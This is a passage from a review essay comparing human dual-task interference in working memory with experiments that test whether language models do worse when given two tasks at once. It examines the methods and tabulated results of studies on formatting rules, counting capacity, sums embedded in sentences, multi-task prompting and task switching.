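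A test that scores only accuracy can miss part of the interference. In Experiments 1 and 3 of the collaboration, people did the sums no less accurately, but a later analysis of response times found that they had slowed down a little. Greeno, Morey and Popov (2025) found slowing in all four of their experiments. People took longer over the second task as each new memory item arrived, but the slowing levelled off when they had to remember only two items.

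Sometimes only one of the two tasks appears to suffer. In the poem study, remembering letters or locations had no measurable effect on how quickly or accurately the students recited and stacked. They had practised these activities until they stopped improving, which may have protected their performance. But with only ten people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Which task suffers also depends on which one people prioritize. Pougeon and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people had to keep up their full performance on one task while researchers measured how well they could still do the other. People kept far more of their processing ability when they prioritized memory than they kept of their memory when they prioritized processing, though they still remembered about one letter at the most demanding setting. This fits the collaboration's results, in which memory suffered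 every time and the sums only sometimes.

### How much does similarity add?

The domain effect is usually modest and more reliable for verbal than for visuospatial memory. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the memory task the same and vary the material in the second task.

Jaroslawska and colleagues tested whether two tasks interfere more when they are similar, by asking people to remember letters while classifying either words or pictures. Younger adults' memory for the letters fell by 18 percentage points when they classified words and by 11 when they classified pictures. Older adults' memory fell by 28 points in both cases. Different people saw the words and the pictures, and the two younger groups had already differed when they did the memory task alone, which could explain much of the 7-point difference between them. Similarity also affected classification, but only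 when people decided whether an item was living or manufactured. Classification performance then fell by 13 points with words and 9 with pictures. When people judged whether the item was above or below the centre of the screen, it fell by 10 points with either.

Izmalkova, Barmin and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Resources in Working Memory*, added a third task. Thirty-two students remembered digits while classifying letters, or remembered positions while judging whether patterns were symmetrical. The third task was either reciting four digits over and over or clicking a mouse in a fixed pattern. Reciting lowered memory for digits by 8 points more than clicking did. Clicking lowered memory for positions by 4 points more than reciting did, but that difference could be chance. The type of third task mattered only for lists of four to six items. The analysis treated hundreds of trials from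 the same 32 people as independent, so even the 8-point difference is less certain than it looks.

The table puts these results beside those of the two cross-domain studies above. Each figure shows how much lower memory was with a similar second task than with a dissimilar one:

| Study | Verbal memory | Visuospatial memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vergauwe and colleagues (2010) | 0.33 items | 0.21 items (may be chance) |
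| Foerster and colleagues | 72 points | 5 points |
| Izmalkova and colleagues | 8 points | 4 points (may be chance) |
| Jaroslawska and colleagues, younger adults | 7 points | Not measured |
| Jaroslawska and colleagues, older adults | 0 points | Not measured |

The 72 points are an outlier, and reciting a poem at full speed is an unusually direct way to block verbal rehearsal. The 0.33-item effect, averaged over all loads, only just passed the usual threshold for significance. So although a language model would have to satisfy both inequalities, people clearly satisfy only the verbal one in these studies.

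Candice Morey and colleagues have studied the related asymmetry mentioned earlier, in which a verbal load harms visual memory more than a visual load harms verbal memory. Barrouillet and Camos propose that people can maintain words by inner speech as well as by attention, but can maintain locations only by attention. Any demanding task would then harm memory for locations, while a task that also disrupts speech would do extra harm to memory for words. Doherty and Logie suggest that visual memory may have a smaller capacity, so people need to draw on other resources sooner. People may also describe locations to themselves in words, which would make a visual task partly verbal.

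The asymmetry makes the grasping experiment harder to interpret. Placing a ball on a stick impaired memory for shapes but hardly affected memory for letters, which Gunduz Can and colleagues attributed to interference between two spatial tasks. But they didn't test a verbal second task. If any distraction impairs memory for shapes more than memory for letters, the same result could appear without a special conflict between shapes and movement.

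Vergauwe, von Bastian, Morey and colleagues (2022) tried to remove such differences between tasks in *Storage and processing in working memory*. In each of two experiments, about 20 people remembered spoken nonsense words or locations on a screen. After each item, they judged either whether two letters' names rhymed or whether the letters' shapes shared an axis of symmetry. In the first experiment, the two judgements took almost the same time, 1.31 and 1.29 seconds.

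The researchers then used state-trace analysis, which plots memory for words against memory for locations. Each list length gives one point for the rhyming condition and one for the symmetry condition. If rhyming mainly harmed memory for words and symmetry mainly harmed memory for locations, the points would form two separate curves. All the points could lie on one rising curve if both judgements drew on a single resource, and one curve was enough in both experiments.

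This is strong evidence that a domain effect is not inevitable, but the second task was light, occupying people for only about a third of the available time. In the 2010 experiment, where people remembered letters while judging either words or lines, the difference between the two judging tasks was 0.20 items at low load and 0.45 at high load. A domain effect may therefore show up only when the second task leaves people little time to recover.

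In a review, Nozari and Martin (2024) argue that inconsistent use of the term "domain-general" has hindered the whole debate. They conclude that working memory follows largely the same principles for different kinds of material, but that other aspects of it differ in how general they are. For instance, separate verbal and spatial stores could lose information in the same way, so a similar pattern of errors on verbal and spatial tasks would not show that the tasks share a store.

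## Does a second task make a language model worse at both?

Three experiments test whether language models do worse when given two tasks at once, as people do. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) pairs formatting rules with benchmark questions. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) has models count a long row of identical items while doing something else. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) scatters sums among the words of a sentence.

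All three found that a second task can lower performance. None of them shows both tasks getting worse in the same condition by more than the added text would explain, partly because each experiment left something unmeasured:

| Tasks combined | Did each task get a score alone? | Control for added text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting rule and benchmark question | Yes, though every rule came with a writing request | No |
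| Counting and a calibrated load | Counting did; the load was tried alone only to set its difficulty | Yes, two |
| Understanding a sentence and doing sums | Only the sentence task did | Yes |

Only Dai and Fan tested models close to the current generation, so the size of the other effects may not carry over.

### Formatting rules and benchmark questions

Mittal treats following a formatting rule as a kind of prospective memory, since the model has to act on the rule while it is busy with something else. The rules came from IFEval, a collection of prompts with rules that a program can check. Each of the 90 prompts combined a writing request with a rule, such as an article to be written entirely in capital letters. Mittal recorded how often models followed the rule, then added another task to the end of the same prompts and recorded it again. The added task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice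 exam question, one or more school maths problems, or a news article to summarise. These are the percentages of replies that followed the rule:

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Exam question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
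| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| News summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Compliance fell in every case, by an average of 8.9 points for o4-mini, 10.2 for DeepSeek and 6.0 for Llama. Some of the smaller falls could be due to chance, including all three that o4-mini showed with a single added question. Adding more work did not always lower compliance further, since DeepSeek and Llama followed the rule more often with three maths problems than with one.

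The effect depended heavily on the type of rule. When the added task was one maths problem, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 17 points for o4-mini and Llama and by 50 for DeepSeek. Compliance with a rule that forbade certain words did not fall for any model, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. These figures are rough because there were only six prompts per rule. According to Mittal, the difference arises because a ban applies to every token the model writes, while a rule about the ending applies only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else.

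The failures suggest another explanation. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and allowed no words after it, and the added task was a news summary. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which the checking program counted as a failure. In another case, o4-mini correctly gave three bullet points with names for a dog, but then used four dashes to set out its arithmetic, and the program counted seven bullet points. A person given the same two requests might well have done the same.

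Mittal inspected 187 replies in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule that it had followed before. Mittal classified 169 of them as cases where the model followed the rule in one part of the reply and broke it in another. In many of these, the model seems to have applied the rule to only part of the reply rather than forgotten it. This could also explain why models followed bans on words so well. The forbidden words usually relate to the original writing request, so the solution to a maths problem would be unlikely to contain them even if the model didn't apply the ban there.

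### What the reminder did

In a second version of the prompt, Mittal put the rule at the top under a heading in capitals that called it important, and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow it. Compliance was between 90 and 100 percent for every model and every added task. In most cases this was higher than with no added task.

The reminder may explain little of the improvement. The new prompt also dropped the original writing request, so the model had only the benchmark question to answer and it was clearer which part of the reply the rule covered. Mittal acknowledges that the prompt changed several things at once and that the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

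A further experiment gives a cleaner estimate because it added or removed only the reminder. Models wrote about a neutral topic, such as the history of bridges, while following one to five rules and solving up to three maths problems. On average, the reminder raised the share of replies that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In a few conditions, compliance was 20 or more points lower with the reminder, but each condition had only ten prompts, so chance could easily produce differences that large.

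In the same experiment, the maths problems lowered compliance more when there were more rules to follow, for two of the models. With one rule, adding three problems lowered o4-mini's compliance from 100 to 97 percent and left Llama's at 100. With five rules, adding them lowered o4-mini's compliance from 55 to 32.5 percent and Llama's from 95 to 75. DeepSeek showed the reverse, with compliance falling from 100 to 85 percent with one rule and staying at 65 with five.

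### Did the rules make the answers worse?

In Mittal's most striking result, o4-mini's maths accuracy fell from 93 percent on one problem without a formatting rule to 27 percent on three problems with the rule. Mittal did not test three problems without the rule, so the fall could come from the rule, the extra problems or both. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) examines the effect of extra problems by changing only how many a prompt contains.

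Another reason to doubt that the rule caused the collapse is that o4-mini scored 54 percent with five problems and a rule, twice its score with three problems and a rule. If keeping a rule in mind left too little capacity for the maths, five problems should have been at least as hard as three.

The fair comparison uses the same single question with and without a rule:

| Question | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
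| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 88.8 → 88.9 | 92.2 → 91.5 | 91.1 → 90.7 |
| Exam | 82.2 → 76.5 | 77.8 → 68.4 | 81.1 → 71.3 |
| One maths problem | 93.3 → 85.9 | 87.8 → 84.4 | 94.4 → 83.3 |

Maths accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points, and exam accuracy by 6 to 10. DeepSeek's 3-point drop on maths could be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that the second task does reduce accuracy.

Some of that loss in accuracy may come from the scoring. For maths, the program took the last number in the reply as the answer. For exam questions, it looked for a standard phrase and, if it found none, took the first capital letter from A to D. A rule that requires a postscript or a reply in all capitals could therefore lead the program to the wrong number or letter even when the model had solved the problem. Trivia answers counted as correct wherever they appeared in the reply, in upper or lower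 case, and accuracy on trivia hardly changed. But trivia is also the easiest of the three, which might explain the difference instead. Having a person mark a sample of the replies could settle the question.

Mittal describes the interference as running in both directions, but the evidence for each direction comes from different prompts. Compliance fell in the prompts without the reminder. The accuracy figures come from the prompts with the reminder, where models followed the rules more often than they had with no added task. So performance on each task fell in some condition, but these figures don't show both falling in the same condition.

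The experiment also has no control prompt of matching length. This matters little for a single maths problem, which added only about 70 tokens to the prompt, but more for the news articles, which added about 800.

### Counting while doing something else

For the primary task, Dai and Fan asked models to count the identical items in a row, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas in between. They then repeated the question with longer rows. The task is simple to describe, but every model eventually fails it. Most models answered exactly up to some length and then failed within a narrow range of lengths.

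The *counting capacity* is the length beyond which a model no longer gives the exact answer most of the time. To estimate it, Dai and Fan assume that the chance of an exact answer depends on the length *n* in a simple way:

chance of an exact answer = p₁ if n ≤ τ, and p₂ if n > τ, where p₁ > ½ > p₂

They take a model's capacity to be the cut-off τ that makes the observed series of right and wrong answers most likely, so an isolated mistake at a short length doesn't count as the limit. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

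This is a good primary task for two reasons. First, it measures the point at which a model fails, so near-perfect scores can't mask a loss. Second, writing notes helps less than usual, because the items are identical and the model can't tie a note such as "40 so far" to a particular place in the row. Among 77 models that could run with or without a reasoning trace, the median change in capacity from turning reasoning on was zero.

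For the dual-task experiment, Dai and Fan put another task in front of the row, and the model replied with two numbers, one for each task. They used three kinds of load:

- In the *pointer chain*, the model followed a series of links from one to the next and reported where it ended.
- In the *row rule*, it applied a rule to a row of digits, such as changing every 3 into a 7, and reported how many of one digit there would then be.
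- In the *grid rule*, it did the same with a two-dimensional grid.

They set the row and grid rules at 60 percent of the largest size each model could handle alone. They also used two controls that added text and required a short answer but very little work. One was a grid about as long as the real ones, with its answer already printed in the prompt. The other was an encyclopedia passage with an easy question about a fact it stated.

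Dai and Fan measured the capacity five times in each condition, for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the average capacity, its ratio to the capacity when counting alone, and how often the model got the other task right:

| Before the row | Gemini: capacity | Gemini: other task | Claude: capacity | Claude: other task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 357 (1.00) | – | 95 (1.00) | – |
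| Grid with printed answer (control) | 324 (0.91) | 100% | 88 (0.93) | 100% |
| Passage with question (control) | 367 (1.03) | 100% | 85 (0.90) | 100% |
| Pointer chain | 332 (0.93) | 100% | 63 (0.67) | 100% |
| Row rule | 387 (1.08) | 89% | 87 (0.92) | 91% |
| Grid rule | 291 (0.81) | 92% | 84 (0.89) | 65% |

The clearest result is that following the pointer chain reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity. Its capacity was between 62 and 64 in all five measurements, well below the average for either control. The total loss was 31.6 items. The matched-length control accounts for 6.8 of them, which leaves 24.8 for the work of following the chain. This is large dual-task interference by the standards set out earlier. It is somewhat surprising, because when models do each task alone, they can follow chains much longer than the number of rows they can count.

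Claude followed the chain correctly every time in the second task, so only the first task showed a measured loss. But Sperling and Dosher complained about a perfect score in the experiment on repeating speech too, and Claude might have made mistakes on a longer chain.

With the grid rule, Claude could count about as far as with the controls, but it got only 65 percent of the grids right. Counting may have lowered its grid score, but we can't be sure because Dai and Fan don't report Claude's score on the same grids without counting. They assumed that the model could comfortably handle a grid at 60 percent of its capacity.

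Their earlier, single measurements cast some doubt on that assumption. Claude got 68 percent of the grids right at 60 percent of its measured capacity, 66 percent at 90 percent and 68 percent at 120 percent. Above 100 percent, it should have gotten fewer than half right even with no other task. The measured capacity is therefore a poor guide to how well Claude would do on these grids alone, and it is unclear how much of the 35 percent error rate comes from counting.

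Only the grid rule seemed to affect Gemini 3.7 Flash. It lowered capacity by 66 items, but the matched-length control also lowered it by 33. The remaining 33-item difference could be chance (p = 0.24), because this model's capacity varied a lot between measurements.

### Effects that disappeared on repetition

That variation nearly led to a wrong conclusion. Dai and Fan first measured each condition once, and the row rule appeared to cut Gemini's capacity by 36 percent and Claude's by 28 percent, which would have been strong evidence of dual-task interference in both models. When they measured each condition five times, Gemini counted slightly further with the row rule than without it, and Claude's capacity fell no more than it did with the controls.

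The cause seems to be that a model occasionally loses count early for no apparent reason. Gemini's five capacities with the pointer chain were 382, 382, 286, 222 and 390. Anyone who ran only the fourth measurement would have reported a loss of more than a third. Many tests of language models run each condition only once, so their results could be misleading in the same way.

Dai and Fan also tried three smaller models with public weights. These models could solve almost none of the row and grid rules, so their results don't measure how much a second task reduces performance. In the controls, putting harmless text before the row cut Qwen3.6-35B's capacity nearly in half, to 0.56 of its usual value with one control and 0.52 with the other. Gemma 4 26B's capacity fell to 0.78 of its usual value with the passage. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, counted at least as far as it did without the added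 text.

Dai and Fan found that, in each model, one load lowered the count, though the evidence for Gemini was much weaker. They say this is consistent with a shared resource but also with other kinds of interference.

### Sums inside sentences

People under strain rely more on plausibility and less on grammar to understand a sentence. If they read that "the cocktail blended the bartender", they are more likely to think that the bartender blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara tested whether a second task has the same effect on language models.

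They took long sentences that began with a plausible or an implausible event and inserted the parts of a sum between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". Afterwards they asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail. There were three conditions:

- In the *single* condition, the sentence contained no sums.
- In the *noisy* condition, it contained sums, and the prompt told the model to ignore them.
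- In the *dual* condition, it contained the same sums, and the model had to solve them and then answer the question.

The noisy condition is a matched-length control and also a control for jumbled text, since it interrupts the sentence in exactly the same places. For each condition, Emura and Sugawara calculated a plausibility gap:

gap = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

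If the gap is larger in the dual condition than in the noisy one, solving the sums has made the model rely more on plausibility, beyond any effect of reading them.

Three of the seven models showed this pattern. For four of the six sentence types, GPT-4o did worse on implausible sentences in the dual condition than in either of the others. The results for o3-mini and o4-mini were similar, but the effect was tiny because both stayed close to 100 percent accuracy throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse when the sums appeared in the text, and having to solve them made no clear difference. Without the noisy condition, the second task would have seemed to lower the performance of all seven models.

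The three affected models most often misread sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which sounds sensible if the reader skips the small words. GPT-4o also had trouble with passive sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Errors were most frequent when the sums had 30-digit numbers.

Emura and Sugawara also gave the test to 33 people, using only sums of two one-digit numbers. After they applied the same exclusion rules as for the models, 14 people remained:

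| Sentences | Single | Noisy | Dual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

On implausible sentences, people lost 8 points when the sums appeared and another 9 when they had to solve them. The plausibility gap grew from 2.5 points in the single condition to 3.5 in the noisy one and 6.4 in the dual one, as it also grew in GPT-4o. However, the human sample was too small for Emura and Sugawara to run statistical tests. The procedures also differed, since people saw one word at a time and typed each answer when they reached the end of a sum, while a model had the whole text in its context from the start.

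### The missing half of the result

The experiment can't show whether having to understand the sentence made the models worse at the sums, because they never did the sums alone. GPT-4o got about 99 percent of sums right with numbers of up to five digits, 50 percent when it had to add three ten-digit numbers, and 4 percent with three 30-digit numbers. Those failures may also just reflect how hard it is to add long numbers.

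Emura and Sugawara also discarded every trial in which the model got a sum wrong, along with any type of sum that the model got wrong more than 40 percent of the time. They reasonably wanted to exclude models that skipped the arithmetic, but this also removes the errors that would show the second task making the arithmetic worse. Suppose a model solves 95 out of 100 sums alone and 80 out of 100 when it also has to understand the sentence. Discarding the 20 trials with wrong answers leaves 80 trials with every sum correct, which hides the 15-point drop.

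Discarding trials with wrong sums may also distort the measured drop in sentence comprehension. If the model sometimes does better on one task by doing worse on the other, the trials with correct sums will tend to be those in which comprehension was worst, and the drop will look too large. If some trials are harder than others on both tasks, the remaining trials will be the easier ones, and the drop will look too small.

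The instructions also favoured the sums, telling the model to prioritise solving them over answering the question about the sentence. We know from Baddeley and Hitch's six-letter experiment how much such an instruction can shift the loss from one task to the other. The model also had to write out every sum before it answered in the dual condition, so its replies had a different format from those in the noisy condition.

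None of this would be hard to fix. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) has models give the answer to a side task, such as a multiplication, in its own field of the output, where a program can score it. Emura and Sugawara already had the sum scores for the dual condition, so they needed only to ask for the same sums alone and keep the trials with errors.

### When extra tasks do no harm, or help

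Other experiments show that adding a task can leave performance unchanged or even improve it. In an early example, *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 5,000 problems with two or three parts each. They compared asking for all the parts in one prompt with asking for them one at a time, and counted a problem as solved only if every part was right.

The researchers had expected separate prompts to work better, but the strongest models of the time did better with everything in one prompt. On problems whose parts did not depend on each other, using one prompt raised GPT-4's score from 35.7 to 42.5 percent and Llama-2-70B's from 9.4 to 20.0 percent. On problems where each part built on the one before, it raised GPT-4's score from 25.8 to 43.2 percent.

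Son and colleagues then examined 107 cases that GPT-4 solved only with the combined prompt. When asked separately, it had given no answer in a quarter of these cases, often because none of the options seemed right, and several answers in another 8 percent. Seeing the next part apparently made it clear that the model had to commit to one answer. In 6 percent it used information from a later part, and in 3 percent it planned ahead. The other 58 percent showed no clear pattern. So at least a third of these gains came from a hint about what kind of answer was wanted, which has little to do with the capacity to do two things at once.

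The benefit disappeared when the parts were less related. In a smaller test, mostly of translation and summarisation, the combined prompt lowered the score on the first part for 10 of the 11 models and the final score for nine. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.48 to 0.38 on the first part, and its final score fell from 0.37 to 0.31. GPT-4's score fell from 0.47 to 0.39 on the first part, but its final score fell only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.38. This is close to a decline on both tasks, but the test did not control for length, and the models are long out of date.

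*Degradation of Multi-Task Prompting Across Six NLP Tasks and LLM Families* (2025) tested six small models on 500 film reviews, adding tasks one by one. At first the models only had to copy each review into JSON, a structured data format. Later they also had to translate it into Italian, say whether it was positive, name its main emotion, identify the film's genre and list the people, organisations and places it mentioned.

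The results varied widely between models. Qwen3 4B was almost unaffected, with its accuracy on genre falling only from 61.2 to 57.5 percent when the last task was added. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on genre fell from 38.4 to 3.2 percent, and its accuracy on emotions fell from 31.1 percent with four tasks to 1.5 percent with six. Yet it was still about 90 percent accurate at judging whether a review was positive. A general shortage of capacity would not obviously explain why the model failed at identifying emotions but not at this similar task.

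Some scores rose when tasks were added. DeepSeek R1 7B copied 32.0 percent of reviews correctly when that was its only task and 70.6 percent when it had all six tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's translations improved from 12.2 to 31.6 on a standard 100-point scale when the model also had to say whether the review was positive. The low starting scores suggest that the shorter prompts were unclear to these models and that the later instructions compensated for this.

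Only the copying task was scored alone. Every other task was added to a prompt that already contained at least one, so for those tasks we can see the effect of adding a third or a sixth task but not a second. On copying, the other five models lost roughly 2 to 6 points between the first prompt and the last.

Larger and newer models seem to lose less accuracy when they do several tasks at once. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight commercial models label tweets about content moderation. The prompts asked for between 1 and 25 labels per tweet, and experts had already provided the correct answers for four of the labels. With up to ten labels, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of the single-label score for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 labels, GPT-5-nano lost 15.5 points, while the other seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1.

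Pipal and colleagues also ran a matched-length control, which asked for only the four labels but included enough background text to make the prompt as long as the one asking for 25. Accuracy was the same as with four labels and no background text, so the drop in accuracy with 25 labels came from the extra labelling rather than the longer prompt. But they had no correct answers for the other 21 labels, so they could measure the drop only on the four.

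## Is the interference worse when the two tasks are alike?

No experiment on language models has answered this clearly. In some results, similar tasks interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones, much as they do in humans. In others, they interfere less, and sometimes they help each other.

To test for a domain effect, researchers first have to decide what makes two tasks alike. The usual labels, verbal and spatial, don't help much with a model that receives all its input as text.

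### What "domain" could mean for a model

Two tasks can resemble each other in at least four ways:

| Meaning of "domain" | A similar pair | A dissimilar pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input modality | Two texts, or two images | A text and an image |
| Subject matter | Two questions about contracts | A contract and a recipe |
| Type of operation | Two multiplications | A multiplication and a summary |
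| Answer format | Two numbers | A number and a paragraph |

Each meaning of "alike" gives a different prediction. Suppose a model has to solve a word problem about tarts and also multiply 34 by 26. If the operation matters, multiplying should harm the word problem more than remembering three words does. If the answer format matters, counting how often "the" appears should do as much harm as multiplying, since it also produces a number. If only modality matters, all these second tasks should do similar harm, apart from differences in difficulty, because they are all text. If subject matter is most important, another problem about tarts should do the most harm.

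Similar tasks may also help a model in a way that dissimilar tasks can't, because language models pick up patterns from examples in their context (in-context learning). One solved algebra problem can therefore help the model solve the next, and this benefit could hide any interference between them.

### Multiplying during a maths problem

The most direct test is CogLoadBench, a benchmark from *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. It has three kinds of primary task:

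- *Maths problems* are short word problems with one numerical answer.
- *Chains* describe five steps in which one invented substance turns into another, and the model has to work out where the chain began.
- *Analogies* attach codes to pairs of words, such as "ho" to Nevada and "!ho" to Las Vegas. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new pair.

Each prompt also contained other problems of the same kind, which the model was supposed to ignore. The prompt began with one of three second tasks: remember the words "tiger, red, July", count every "the" in the prompt, or do a multiplication without writing out the steps. The model reported the result alongside its main answer.

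The researchers tested five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, using 200 problems of each kind. The table gives the average accuracy in percent with its standard error, and the dual-task cost in brackets:

| Primary task | No second task | Remembering | Counting | Multiplying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems | 88.3 ± 1.0 | 88.5 ± 1.1 (−0.2) | 82.2 ± 1.3 (6.1) | 85.1 ± 1.1 (3.2) |
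| Chains | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 95.9 ± 0.8 (1.3) | 94.8 ± 0.8 (2.4) | 94.3 ± 0.9 (2.9) |
| Analogies | 45.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 1.8 (6.5) | 40.8 ± 1.9 (4.2) | 38.6 ± 1.9 (6.4) |

If the type of operation defines the domain, multiplying and maths problems are the same-domain pair, but this pair did not show the most interference. Multiplying lowered scores by 3.2 points on maths problems, about as much as on chains and half as much as on analogies.

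However, comparing the rows doesn't separate the effect of similarity from how fragile each primary task is. The domain effect defined earlier keeps the primary task the same and changes the second one. On maths problems, multiplying lowered the score by 3.4 points more than remembering did, but by 2.9 points less than counting did. So the sign of the domain effect depends on which second task represents the other domain.

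Some second tasks may also be harder than others, whatever the primary task. The chains provide a check on this. Multiplying cost 1.6 points more than remembering on chains, and 3.4 points more on maths problems, so similarity can account for at most the difference:

(3.2 − (−0.2)) − (2.9 − 1.3) = 1.8 points

The standard error of this figure is about 2 points if the averages vary independently, so the figure could easily be due to chance. The same calculation with counting instead of remembering gives −3.4 points, which could also be due to chance. Because the researchers used the same problems in every condition, the true standard errors may be somewhat smaller.

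The result looks a little more like the human pattern if tasks count as alike when their answers have the same format. Counting and multiplying both produce numbers, as maths problems do. On average, these two tasks lower scores by 4.9 points more than remembering does on maths problems, and by 1.4 points more on chains. The difference of 3.5 points is about twice its standard error. But the tasks can be grouped in several ways, and someone who tries them all after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that seems to match the human pattern.

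The rows are also hard to compare because their starting scores differ. The models solved nearly all the chains when they had no second task, so they may have had enough spare capacity to multiply without losing accuracy. For the analogies, the prompt listed three possible rules, so choosing at random would score about 33 percent. The models started at 45 percent, only 12 points higher, and multiplying removed more than half of that advantage. By this measure, analogies suffered most, although they have little in common with multiplication.

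Oddly, one of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, solved more maths problems with a second task than without one: 58.5 percent alone, 70.0 percent when it also multiplied and 73.0 percent when it also remembered words. Among the other four models, multiplying lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points on maths problems, 3.6 on chains and 6.3 on analogies, so the drop was narrowly largest on maths problems. But using the chains to correct for difficulty, as before, gives 1.6 points, almost the same as with all five models.

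The most serious gap is that the researchers scored only the primary task. They give no accuracy for the multiplying, counting or remembering, alone or in combination. A model could have written any number as the product without affecting its score. If the models multiplied carefully during the chains but guessed during the maths problems, the table would understate the interference between similar tasks.

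### Extra questions and summaries

The same researchers found a more consistent difference with real documents. Models had to find a clause in a contract or answer a question about a scientific paper. The prompt also contained four other contract passages or papers, which the models also had to summarise in one condition and answer questions about in another.

The score, called F1, measures how closely the words in an answer match those in a reference answer, from 0 to 100. These are the losses in points compared with having no second task:

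| Model | Contracts, with summary | Contracts, with questions | Papers, with summary | Papers, with questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.5 | 17.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2 | 17.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Extra questions caused more interference than a summary in all eight comparisons. The primary task was also answering a question, so we would expect this result if tasks that use the same operation interfere more. It is the closest result in these studies to a human-like domain effect.

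But it covers only half of the test, because nobody made the summary the primary task and checked whether a second summary harmed it more than extra questions did. Answering several questions may simply be harder than writing a summary, in which case it would lower performance on any primary task. The researchers again scored only the primary answer, so a model could have kept that score high by writing poor summaries.

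### Similar material without a second task

Similar text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't have to do anything with it. CogLoadBench tests this by changing only the problems that the model is told to ignore. If the real problem is about Julia's scones, a dissimilar distractor might be about Gavin's catches in a ball game, and a similar one about Julia's cookies. The similar problem still requires different steps from the real one.

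| Primary task | Dissimilar distractors | Similar distractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Chains | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Analogies | 52.3% | 21.0% |

Scores on the analogies fell well below the 33 percent expected from random guessing, which suggests that the models often applied a rule from the wrong examples. Scores on the chains did not fall, probably because each substance had its own invented name, so the name in the question showed which chain to follow. Similar distractors also lowered scores on the real documents in 23 of 24 comparisons.

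The domain effect is harder to test because a second task that resembles the primary one also adds similar text, which may cause confusion by itself. A control with neutral filler would not detect this, which is a further reason to include a control in which the model is told to skip the second task. A later section covers how a model mixes up similar items internally.

### Switching between unlike tasks

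In research on conversations, switching tasks often harms a model's performance more than continuing with the same task. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *LLM Task Interference*. They gave models a conversation with up to six solved examples of one task, then asked a question from another task. They compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy when asked the same question on its own.

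To see whether the distance between tasks mattered, Gupta and colleagues had several large language models rank the tasks by their similarity. These are the changes in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, relative to having no conversation beforehand:

| Earlier task | Similarity to algebra | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 1 (most similar) | −1.8% | +37.7% |
| Questions about tweets | 2 | −15.1% | −4.4% |
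| News summaries | 3 | −21.4% | −15.9% |
| Judging film reviews | 4 (least similar) | −13.0% | +10.9% |

For both models, algebra suffered least when the earlier task was also algebra. Beyond that, similarity explained little, since film reviews ranked as the least similar task but did less harm than news summaries. When the final task was judging film reviews, most changes were only a few percent in either direction.

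The large percentages in the table come from a small and difficult test. It had only 99 four-option algebra questions, and Mistral-7B got 21 percent right with no conversation, slightly less than random guessing would give. Its 15.9 percent drop amounts to about three questions. Some models also became more likely to answer in a form that the scoring program could not read.

*Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024) comes closer to a dual-task experiment because the model has to solve every problem in the prompt. Models such as GPT-3.5 could often solve several reasoning problems from one source about as well as they solved each alone, or better. With problems from different sources, accuracy was lower than expected from their single-problem scores, even with only two or four problems. By this report's formula, that is a negative domain effect. The models are old, but the result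 shows that similarity can help when one set of instructions and one answer format suit every problem.

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, extended the conversation experiment to images. They combined three text tasks with three image tasks, which included describing a picture and answering questions about one. Four models saw one, three or five solved examples and then a new question. Instead of comparing this with no conversation, Kawarada and colleagues compared it with a conversation of the same length about the same task:

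switch cost = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

With five examples, switching tasks lowered the score by 3.6 to 11.7 percentage points more when the modality changed than when it stayed the same. Whether both tasks required reasoning made no reliable difference. A change of answer format lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by an extra 6.6 points but had no reliable effect on the other three models.

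Almost all of the harm from changing modality occurred in one direction:

| Model | From text to image | From image to text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −35.5% | −4.5% |
| Gemma-3n | −42.7% | −7.8% |
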